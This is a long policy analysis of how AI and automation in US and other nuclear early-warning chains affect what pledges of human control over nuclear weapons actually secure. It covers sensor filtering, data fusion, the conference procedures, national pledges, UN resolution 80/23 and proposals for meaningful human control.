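# Human judgment over nuclear weapons when AI shapes the warning data

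## How a missile warning reaches the person who decides

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of sensors, computers, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The American version comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Several nuclear-armed states have said that a human will stay in control of any decision to use these weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on something close to that in November 2024. But the person who decides learns of a missile only through a report, and machines have found, filtered and combined most of the information in it. It is therefore unclear what a pledge of human control secures when the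 person giving the order relies on information that machines assembled.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI spread across nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and the systems around it "may create false confidence in the information" on which leaders rely. He adds that leaders may not know AI had any part in producing that information.

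A step is *upstream* if it happens before the information reaches the person who decides. *Data fusion* means combining reports from several sensors or intelligence sources into one track, assessment or picture, and nearly all of it happens upstream. A human is *in the loop* if an action requires a person's authorisation, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself but a person can stop it. Both terms describe one action at a time, so a state can keep a human in the loop for launch while software passes warning data along without anyone's approval.

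The American warning chain is the best documented. The account below combines sources that differ considerably in age and authority, including a 1980 Senate report, a Pentagon handbook, an unofficial timeline by a former missile launch officer, and a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces) that may since have been replaced.

### From the plume to a first judgment

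A missile's motor burns for several minutes after launch, and infrared satellites pick up the hot plume almost at once. Computers compare it with the plumes of earlier missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar in infrared. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a pair of false alerts in June 1980, called it "a continuing problem" to catch every launch without flooding the system with irrelevant detections.

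*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 STRATCOM document that divides missile warning into three roles. Detection picks an event out of background noise, such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination works out whether the event threatens anything the United States cares about. Notification sends the result to the command centres. According to the instruction, operators in each role can trade performance against the rate of anomalous reports, but they can never bring that rate to zero. The instruction also allows either the sensor system or an operator to release a notification, so even on paper the first step does not require a person.

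A ground station in Colorado fuses the satellite data into event reports. The same station also serves commanders of forces abroad, who may have only minutes before a short-range missile lands. For these commanders, the instruction sets a policy of "assured" warning, which allows more false reports in exchange for speed. Reports of an attack on the American homeland are meant to be unambiguous. Hayes points out that the two services share satellites and ground equipment, so one fault could affect both. The service for forces abroad also has a small human check, which requires an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one.

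Radars then track the object itself after its motor has burned out, and computers use the track to predict where it will land. The main radars are in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. If a radar doesn't find what the satellites reported, the warning staff have grounds to dismiss the report.

That staff sits mainly at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and at STRATCOM, with further command posts at the Pentagon and a backup site. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists four steps in their work: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Correlation is the closest official term to data fusion, and it covers intelligence reports as well as sensor data. In the warning step, staff look at automated displays and then confirm them by voice with the sensor sites.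 In *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account from Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director does this "immediately", then tells the other posts whether the launch threatens North America. Voice confirmation is important because it lets staff check the combined data with the crew operating the sensor.

Assessment, the last of the four, rests on the sensor information and the NORAD commander's judgment of whether it is valid. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must state within minutes whether their confidence in the threat is nil, medium or high. If they report nil, the process stops and no one alerts the president. Most alarms end at or before this point.

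### The conferences, the briefing and the order

The command posts compare their evidence in a series of conference calls. In 1980 there were three kinds, each bringing in more senior people than the last. Duty officers held a *missile display conference* to look at the data, and the NORAD commander ended it by judging whether there was a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, and the participants ordered early steps to help the forces survive. A *missile attack conference* would then add the president.

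Hart and Goldwater published the counts, which show how much the lower levels filtered out.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |

Four threat assessment conferences met over the same eighteen months. Two began with real objects in flight (a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch) and two with faults in American computer and communications equipment. No missile attack conference had ever met.

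The names of these conferences have since changed. The 2011 instruction mentions "National Event and National Threat conferences". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an escalating series that ends with a conference to oversee the transmission of orders. No current counts of how often the conferences meet are public.

The military takes some actions before the conferences finish. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to President Carter, Defense Secretary Brown (1980) explained that the Air Force no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Because the bombers sat on the ground, their crews had to raise their alert status on any missile warning, however unlikely it later turned out to be. Starting the engines is far short of attacking, but it is still a military move made on unconfirmed data, well below the level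 at which any pledge about human control applies.

The sources differ on when the president joins the process. In the 1980 procedure, the president came in at the last step. In Blair's timeline, a report of medium or high confidence is enough to bring the president onto the line before the ground radars have detected anything. Hays also thinks that a warning from the current infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. If so, the radar data would arrive after deliberation had begun and would have a weaker role than it had in the 1980 procedure.

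The briefing covers the threat, the available responses and their consequences, "mainly civilian casualties in Russia", and ends with a recommendation from STRATCOM's commander. Hart and Goldwater had urged that judging whether the country is under attack stay separate from responding, and found no one who disagreed. The separation formally survives, because NORAD's commander still makes the assessment for North America. But Blair reports that STRATCOM became steadily more central to assessing the indications and notifying the president, sometimes by a direct phone call outside the formal procedure. The command that would carry out the strike therefore also plays a large part in describing the attack. Other senior advisers join the call if they can be reached in time, but they only listen unless the president asks for their views.

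The president can stop the process by not ordering a response. If the president chooses one, the Pentagon's war room issues a challenge that the president must answer with secret codes, then sends a very short message to the submarines, missile crews and bombers. The crews check the message against their own codes and will not act on it if it is invalid. At least two people must act together at the critical points, so a lone officer cannot launch. These checks confirm that the order is genuine, but none of them tests whether the attack is real. Nobody can disable the land-based missiles after launch, though commanders can still recall bombers. According to published accounts, the president is the last person whose job includes doubting the warning, and has the least direct contact with the evidence.

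### Two sensors, and what they confirm

The best-known technical safeguard in this chain is *dual phenomenology*, the rule that two kinds of sensor based on different physical principles should agree before anyone declares an attack. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect solid objects. Sunlight reflecting off clouds might cause a false alarm on a satellite, but it should not produce a radar track.

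It is unclear how binding the rule is. Hays describes it as a requirement for independent confirmation. The U.S. Department of Defense uses weaker language, saying that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment the greatest possible credibility. That wording would allow a commander to report an attack based on only one source. The term appears in the 1980 Senate report and the released 2011 instruction, although Hays says it does not occur in unclassified government documents. Anyone drafting a requirement can therefore cite official usage of the term.

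The two-sensor rule protects against one sensor being fooled. It gives much less protection against a fault where both sensors' data passes through the same computers and links, because a single error there can make both reports wrong at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

### Tactical and strategic warning

The warning described so far is *tactical*, meaning that instruments have detected missiles in flight. The 2011 instruction defines *strategic* warning as notice, probably from intelligence sources, that hostilities "may be imminent". This notice may come minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand. A reviewer whom Hayes quotes objected that "imminent" conflates a technical alarm on a scale of minutes with a broader judgment, based mostly on non-technical signs, on a scale of hours or days.

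Other sources also differ on what counts as strategic or tactical warning. Saltini and colleagues include the detection of a launch under strategic warning, while a U.S. Space Force directive says that ground radars provide tactical warning. A drafter has to define the term in the text, because readers could disagree about whether a clause covering "strategic warning systems" includes the satellites.

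Intelligence that an enemy is dispersing its missiles changes how an officer reads an ambiguous plume an hour later. Correlation, as the Pentagon describes it, deliberately combines intelligence with sensor data. An error in an intelligence summary can therefore affect a launch decision even when every warning sensor is working correctly, and a review of only the satellites and radars would miss it.

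### Launch on warning

How much a warning matters depends on when a state plans to fire. *Launch on warning* means firing nuclear forces after an attack is detected and before the incoming warheads land. Hays distinguishes it from waiting for the first detonations and from riding out the whole attack before choosing a response. American plans contain elements of all three, and the government deliberately keeps its preference ambiguous so that no enemy can count on a delay.

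A president who launches on warning has only the picture assembled from warning data, while one who waits for the warheads to land will have proof that no display can supply. That proof includes data from sensors, most of them on GPS satellites, that detect nuclear explosions. In Blair's timeline, the land-based missiles launch just before the incoming warheads arrive, and the submarines fire later. The pressure to launch on warning therefore comes mainly from the missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy. In a slower crisis, as Shanahan notes, leaders might have days or weeks, and AI's upstream influence would then come through intelligence and planning.

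### Russia, China and other states

Other countries have disclosed far less. Russia, like the United States, pairs warning satellites with large ground radars. The Soviet system produced a famous false alarm in 1983, when the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a satellite warning to be wrong. Saltini and colleagues group the Russian and American systems together because both are vast, date from the Cold War, and leave the decision to one person. China's system is simpler, and they expect it to adopt new technology faster because it isn't held back by old hardware. India and Pakistan assign the decision to collective bodies, with command centres close to the seat of government.

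These differences affect where an inspector would look. In older systems, AI is likely to be added on top of existing parts, so an inspector could compare its output with theirs. A newer system may have AI built in from the start and offer no such comparison. Collective decision-making is a less reliable safeguard than it seems, because committee members who all see the same fused picture can all make the same mistake.

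### Computers were already there

The reliance on computers for attack warning predates AI. The United States started building a computerised air defence network, SAGE, in the early 1950s. In 1980 Brown told Carter that missile flight times were so short that a "semi automated" system had to combine data from several sensors and display it. He accepted that the automated parts would sometimes mislead, but was confident that human safeguards would catch every false alert. Hart and Goldwater described the dependence more bluntly: "We could not do this task without computers". By 2011 software was also discarding duplicate messages that reached the processing centre by more than one route.

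In June 1980, a faulty chip began inserting false missile counts into the messages NORAD sent to command posts. Staff there could recognize the error because they also received data directly from the satellites and coastal radars, which showed no missiles, and because the false counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. Using AI to combine the sensor data raises the new question of whether staff could still check the original data and whether errors would still be recognizable.

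## What the human-in-the-loop pledges say and leave out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that humans will control their nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. Their statements sound alike, but they put the human at different points between the sensor and the launch, which are easiest to identify by the verb. A pledge that a person must *decide* applies to the leader who receives the warning, and a pledge that a person must *execute* applies to the officers and crews who carry out the order. A pledge covers the satellites, computers and watch staff only if a person must also take part in *informing* the decision.

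### Deciding, executing and informing

The United States has endorsed human control over informing, making and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the texts in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* show. In a joint paper to a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference in August 2022, the American, British and French governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed only the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

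Suppose a state's warning system ran entirely on software, with no human monitoring it, and the president ordered a strike based on its output. The state would break the 2022 pledge but comply with the wording of the other two.

Section 1638 is narrow, but it is strict about what the person does. A "positive" action means that someone has to act before the order goes forward. Software that launched the missiles unless an officer stopped it would not meet this standard, because the launch could proceed without the officer doing anything. The Biden–Xi statement has no such detail, so each government can decide what "control" involves.

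The American pledge on informing the president's decisions has changed. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" those decisions. In May 2026, ahead of that year's NPT conference, the Trump administration promised one "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions", without the words "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the later text as a reaffirmation, and it may be only that, but the new wording changes what officials could argue. Under the older text, if a critic asked which person controlled a particular step in the warning process, officials could reply that the step wasn't critical. They can't give that reply under the newer text, but because it no longer mentions separate actions, they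 could argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough.

| Text | Where the human comes in | Does it reach the warning data? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | No |
| Pakistan, reply to a 2024 UN resolution | "Meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Only if "meaningful" covers the information |
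| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Probably not |
| China, white paper of November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility", and control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference | A "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| US, UK and French paper, August 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Yes, for steps that count as critical |
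| US report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, but how far is unclear |

The stated purpose in China's text is "to prevent unauthorized actions". A leader who orders a strike because of a false warning is acting with full authority, so the wording seems to address a different danger.

Russia's pledge is the broadest and the least specific. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces was more concrete in December 2024. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the forces had not yet fully worked out the AI they were introducing even for routine tasks. That objection could stop applying as the technology improves.

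In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which openly leaves room for AI in those systems. In 2024 Pakistan endorsed broader language than its own statement contains, in the Blueprint for Action from a summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain and France also endorsed the Blueprint, which repeats the 2022 wording about informing decisions. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

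### What "in the loop" means for information

The Pentagon wrote its 2012 definition of "in the loop" for weapons that need an operator's "selection and authorization to engage specific targets". It fits a launcher, where the operator authorises a single event. It does not fit a warning system, which produces a constant stream of detections, tracks and assessments that no one "engages".

Read strictly, a pledge to keep a human in the loop for informing decisions would require a person to approve each machine output before it moved to the next step, and no warning system could work like that. If the 2011 STRATCOM instruction is still in force, the United States would fail this requirement even without any AI, because the instruction lets a sensor system release a notification by itself.

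On a loose reading, the pledge requires only that people take part somewhere in the process. The existing conference calls would then satisfy it, even if everyone on the line were looking at the same AI-generated display and couldn't check it. The 2022 paper's phrase "control and involvement" doesn't settle whether this reading is correct. An officer who reads a machine's assessment aloud to the next command post is involved but doesn't control anything.

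The word "critical" allows a middle position between the two, because it limits the duty to the steps that matter most. However, Su and colleagues found that neither nuclear-armed nor non-nuclear-armed states had fully spelled out which actions critical to informing a decision must be left to humans. A sensible test would be whether an error in a step could change the assessment that reaches the leader. That test would include steps that someone reviewing every alert would never see, such as a filter discarding a detection or a program merging two tracks into one.

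*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it analyse and interpret large streams of data. STRATCOM does much besides missile warning, so the remark doesn't show that AI is assessing launches. But two months later the US government promised a human in the loop for informing the president. The two statements are consistent only if the human can supervise machine analysis without redoing it, and the pledge doesn't specify how close that supervision must be.

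### Resolution 80/23

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for human control over systems as well as decisions. Mexico proposed it (Bjertén and Varella, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, 2025), and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The resolution isn't legally binding.

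It has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this principle and put it into practice, and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to report on how they do this, though only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".
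3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in the existing disarmament forums.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in 2026.

The word "initiate" in the second paragraph may cover more than its drafters intended. If an AI system released a launch report on its own, and that report set off the conferences that end with the president, someone could argue that the system had initiated a decision. A government would probably answer that the decision begins only when the president starts to deliberate, and the resolution doesn't settle which reading is correct.

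The preamble comes closer than the operative paragraphs to addressing AI's effect on warning data. The Assembly expresses concern there about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and about AI producing misleading outputs. The operative paragraphs call for "control and oversight" but don't define either term or mention early warning. That omission could matter because states define nuclear command, control and communications differently. Su and colleagues report that the American definition includes systems for situational awareness, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control. A Chinese official could therefore accept the Assembly's demand but maintain that it doesn't apply to early-warning radar.

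A later text does name warning systems. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in "early warning systems" as well as in command and control. This is the most precise wording about scope, but it comes from countries that have no such systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

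Several states that opposed resolution 80/23 or abstained had already promised much of what it calls for. Mennesson and Harjani set out the states' reasons in a January 2026 analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command and control, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution covered too narrow a range of risks and did not account for differences in how states run these systems and how much they disclose.

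The Western objection is accurate about the text. The only benefits of AI that the drafters mention concern disarmament, such as better verification, and they don't consider whether AI might make a warning more accurate. But a government that wants those benefits could still publish a policy on human control, so the objection doesn't explain much of the resistance. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states didn't want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their behaviour.

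A better-known American complaint, about "a global governance regime" for AI, concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general, not 80/23 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that a person have enough information, time, understanding and authority to exercise real control. The term comes from the debate on conventional autonomous weapons. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) traces it to the campaign group Article 36, which in 2013 distinguished meaningful control from perfunctory control, in which a person approves all of the machine's proposals.

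States have discussed what a definition might contain but have never agreed on one. In a 2024 report on those discussions, which Su and colleagues summarise, the UN secretary-general listed "sufficient information" about the weapon and its surroundings, along with the ability to use judgment, limit the weapon's targets, change its mission and switch it off. Some of these elements apply poorly to missile warning, because a warning system has no targets to limit and switching it off during a possible attack would leave the leader without warning data. The need for sufficient information still applies, and it is the element that AI is most likely to affect when it shapes the warning data.

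The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", rather than requiring a human "in the loop". A person can exercise judgment in advance, for example by deciding when and where to deploy a weapon, without being able to intervene later. The word "appropriate" also lets the department decide how much judgment is required. American officials argue that "in the loop" gives a false impression even of ordinary weapons, because nobody can steer a weapon continuously from launch to impact. The United States has nonetheless promised a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, a stricter standard than it applies to conventional ones.

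The word "judgment" is useful for missile warning because a drafter could ask what the NORAD commander needs in order to judge a report well. But a commander who sees only a finished assessment can also exercise judgment, even with very little information to base it on.

In its December 2024 comments to the UN, Russia accepted human control as "an important constraint" on weapons with AI, but opposed putting "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" or "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements. It also objected to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". It argued that none of these terms has a clear definition in international law.

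That is correct as a description of the law, but it is also convenient for a state that would rather avoid a binding text. Russia's own pledge of a "decisive role" for humans under "strict oversight" is no better defined. A drafter can avoid the objection by listing the required actions instead of using the label. Waiting for an agreed definition could take years. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments committed in November 2026 to developing rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, and that Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

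### What control would require

Philosophers have tried to supply the missing definition. In the most influential attempt, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. A system meets the first, *tracking*, if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and the relevant facts of the situation. It meets the second, *tracing*, if at least one of the people who designed or operate it understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for the results.

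Tracking fails when a system responds to the wrong thing. A detector should report a missile because one is coming, but in 1983 Soviet satellites reported missiles because of sunlight on high clouds. A trained model could have the same fault less visibly if it had learned to rely on a feature that usually accompanies launches but sometimes appears without them.

Tracing raises a different problem because the relevant knowledge is divided among people. An engineer may understand the model's weaknesses but have no part in the decision, while the president is responsible for the decision and may not know that the model exists. Adding people to the conference call doesn't satisfy the tracing condition unless at least one person has both the understanding and the responsibility.

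On this account, control does not require a person in the loop, because good design could keep a system responsive to human reasons with nobody approving each step. A person who approves every step may also still lack control. This is helpful for thinking about a process with far too many outputs to review. It is less useful to an inspector, because every real system tracks the right reasons to some degree and the theory provides no threshold or test for either of its two conditions.

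Amoroso and colleagues extend meaningful human control to decision-support systems, which give people information or advice and leave the action to them. Although a human always makes the final choice with these systems, they argue that the human is there partly as a fail-safe, to catch errors the machine can't catch itself. They describe oversight by someone without the time or means to do this as only "a procedural façade of control".

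They therefore propose that decision-makers must be able to do four things:

- assess whether what the system claims to have perceived is true
- form a considered judgment about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice

Nuclear early warning is one of the authors' two main cases. Supporters of AI hope that faster processing will give leaders more time, but the authors doubt it for three reasons. High average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular alarm is a mistake. AI systems sometimes make errors that a human observer never would. And it is often hard to find out why a system reached its conclusion. Each of these problems creates checking work, which could use up the minutes that the AI saved. The authors offer no measurements, so their argument is a reason to test the claimed time savings but doesn't prove them illusory.

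The proposal also leaves open who the "decision-makers" are. A president with a few minutes can't assess whether a detection is true, and never could, even when the computers were much simpler. If the requirement applies to the president alone, every existing warning system fails it, with or without AI. It makes more sense to apply it to the whole chain of command, so that someone can question the data where that is still possible and pass their doubts upward. The authors suggest this reading when they call for clearly assigned responsibilities along the chain, interfaces designed around human limits, and training that encourages scepticism. Whoever drafts the requirement would have to turn these into clauses.

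### A line against automatic launch

The best argument for the short pledges is that states will accept them. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a commitment that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Less than four years later the American and Chinese presidents affirmed much the same thing. No nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23, which is longer and more demanding.

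Governments can make a short pledge without agreeing on a definition of AI or revealing anything about their sensors. A breach would also be easy to describe, as a launch that no person had ordered. That gives officials firm grounds to refuse proposals for automatic retaliation, and legislators can build on it. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

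The comparison with resolution 80/23 is weaker evidence than it seems, because that resolution also contains a version of the simple line, and some states objected to the forum or to what the text left out. Not every state has welcomed the simple line, either. Su and colleagues report that the United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear use from its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking wider support. Officials from non-nuclear states had worried that the sentence might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

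Su and colleagues note that some experts call the short pledges "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules come with them. In July 2026, some twenty months after the Biden–Xi meeting, the Arms Control Association found no active talks between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice, though defenders might still call a simple promise a first step. Kimball argues that the speed of AI may weaken oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a related warning from Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat. Fausto accepts that AI might identify threats more accurately, but he said in November 2026 that it could also carry misinformation straight into military responses.

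A ban on automatic launch is worth having, because a machine that fires by itself would remove the last person able to doubt the warning. But the ban does not stop a person from ordering a launch based on a false warning. If Soviet leaders had believed the false satellite warning in 1983 and ordered a strike, they would have satisfied the terms of the Biden–Xi pledge, because a human would have made the decision.

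## Where AI enters the warning chain and what it changes

As far as public sources show, the software that combines American warning data follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, calls this "classic AI". According to the report, the United States is probably also exploring machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples.

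Staff can check a written rule's decision more easily than a machine-learning model's. If a rule rejects a detection because the plume was too dim, an engineer can look up the cut-off. A machine-learning model combines many measurements at once, and often nobody can explain why it rejected a particular detection. Anyone who doubts the result has to check the original data, which is possible only if the system has kept it and there is time.

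AI could take over or extend seven steps before a warning reaches the president. It could filter raw signals, link detections into tracks, classify the object, attribute it to a country, score confidence in the result, rank what appears on the screen, and write summaries of intelligence.

### From raw signals to a named object

Filtering removes the many detections that probably don't matter. Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to the official Space Force article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). That is about five real events a month, such as missile tests and launches in foreign wars.

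The contractor Northrop Grumman has been developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that separates real tracks from false ones, using dozens of features such as motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* gives a lower figure, 70%. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports the 80% figure for infrared satellites in geosynchronous orbit, so it may not hold for other sensors. At the 2023 volume, even an 80% cut would leave about 1,300 false tracks a month.

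Without the filter, operators see the false tracks and can learn from them, for example that they cluster where sunlight hits high cloud. If the filter deletes them, operators lose that experience and can't notice when a deleted track was real. If the filter removed a real missile's track, everyone downstream would see nothing unusual, at least until a radar detected the missile. A false track that got through would seem more credible than before, because operators would know the software had already removed most of the others.

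It is unclear whether the Northrop software deletes anything. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the false events "presented to operators". But John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would mark a doubtful track and still show it to the operator. Marking a track keeps the evidence on the screen but saves less work than deleting it, since someone still has to look at it. A requirement for a filter should therefore specify whether it may delete tracks or only mark them.

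Linking joins separate detections into the track of one moving object. Software already does this, but crews at the sensor sites can still see their own detections and challenge the combined track if it looks wrong. If a model links data from satellites, radars and intelligence reports all at once, the display shows one line per object but not how the model chose which detections to link. The model might merge two missiles into one track, or connect a patch of glare to a piece of debris and produce a track that no real object followed.

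Further along the warning chain, such mistakes would look like an attack of a different size, and a leader might read one missile as an accident and twenty as a first strike. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wrote in a 2026 request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects".

Linking can also weaken the two-sensor rule. Suppose a model uses a satellite report to decide which faint radar returns belong to a missile. The radar track then depends partly on the satellite report it is supposed to confirm, but the screen still shows two sensors in agreement.

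Classification identifies the object as, for example, a warhead, a decoy, a spent rocket stage or a satellite on its way to orbit. A long-range radar in Alaska already separates lethal objects from harmless ones. The Space Force's Combat Forces Command attributes this to "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms", which need not involve machine learning. Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

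An analyst who made the same comparison by eye would see how close the match was, but a model that outputs only the name of a missile type leaves that information out. If its designers gave it no "unknown" category, it will assign a new kind of rocket to the nearest type in its training data. The officer who receives the label would not be able to tell from it that the match was poor.

### From a named object to an assessment

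Attribution means identifying which country launched the missile. DIU wants software that does this faster, "assigning events to specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns". If the missile came from a silo, an officer can check the answer on a map. A submarine launch is harder to attribute because it comes from open ocean, so analysts have to rely on intelligence about whose submarines were nearby.

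A model that combined all this would output a country's name, and the officer could no longer tell whether the name came from a physical measurement or from an assumption about who was likely to attack. The reasoning could also become circular. If intelligence reports indicate that a country is preparing to strike, the model may attribute an ambiguous launch to that country, and staff may then treat the attribution as confirming the intelligence. An error in attribution could lead to retaliation against the wrong country.

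American warning teams already have to report their confidence as nil, medium or high, and other people on the call can ask them why. A model gives a number instead, and one number can stand for very different situations. A score of 70% might mean that two sensors both detected something faint, or that one detected a clear plume and the other detected nothing. Staff would probably want to respond differently to each, but they can't tell which it is from the score alone.

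The score may also be wrong, and the officer reading it cannot tell from the score alone. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right, so that about nine in ten of the tracks it scores at 90% turn out to be real missiles. Engineers can test this for missile detection, using the many archived tracks whose outcome they know, but not for a score that a nuclear attack is under way, because there are no past attacks to count. Models also sometimes give high scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

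When AI ranks warning reports, it determines which ones an operator sees first. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) presents this as a benefit, saying that AI sorts the data in seconds, "surfacing the most important details first". But ranking may put a report that contradicts the rest at the bottom of a list that nobody finishes, whereas operators who work through reports in order of arrival will eventually reach it. This error is particularly hard to investigate afterwards, because the report would be logged as available and the blame would tend to fall on the operator.

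In the last step, summarising intelligence, a paragraph from a language model replaces an analyst's report. An analyst's report usually names its sources, gives their age, and notes any disagreement, and a reader with doubts can telephone the analyst. A summary can lose all of this and still read well. The model can turn three reports that repeat one rumour into "multiple reports indicate", or produce a statement that none of its sources made. Errors in older systems often looked odd, like the patternless missile counts of June 1980, but a mistaken summary would look like any other.

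Shanahan (2026) argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most serious risks may come from indirect effects, such as AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over weapons.

### What is in service and what is planned

DIU's project would cover most of these steps in one product. The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, and find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". It must display data within five seconds of receiving it, and DIU would prefer two. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond.

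The product would send its results both to operators' displays and directly to "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". DIU also wants alerts that suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated process. The same product could therefore run with or without a person checking it, depending on how a later user set it up.

As safeguards, DIU's request requires "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" (a record of where each piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way). Vendors must also document their models and training data so the government can evaluate them. These requirements are sensible, but a person can't read an alert's provenance in five seconds, and an automated process would act without anyone reading it.

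DIU is less strict about testing. It lists the ability to validate the model against representative operational test cases as a "differentiator", which counts in a vendor's favour but isn't compulsory. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition, so any safeguard that DIU leaves out of the prototype may be difficult to add later.

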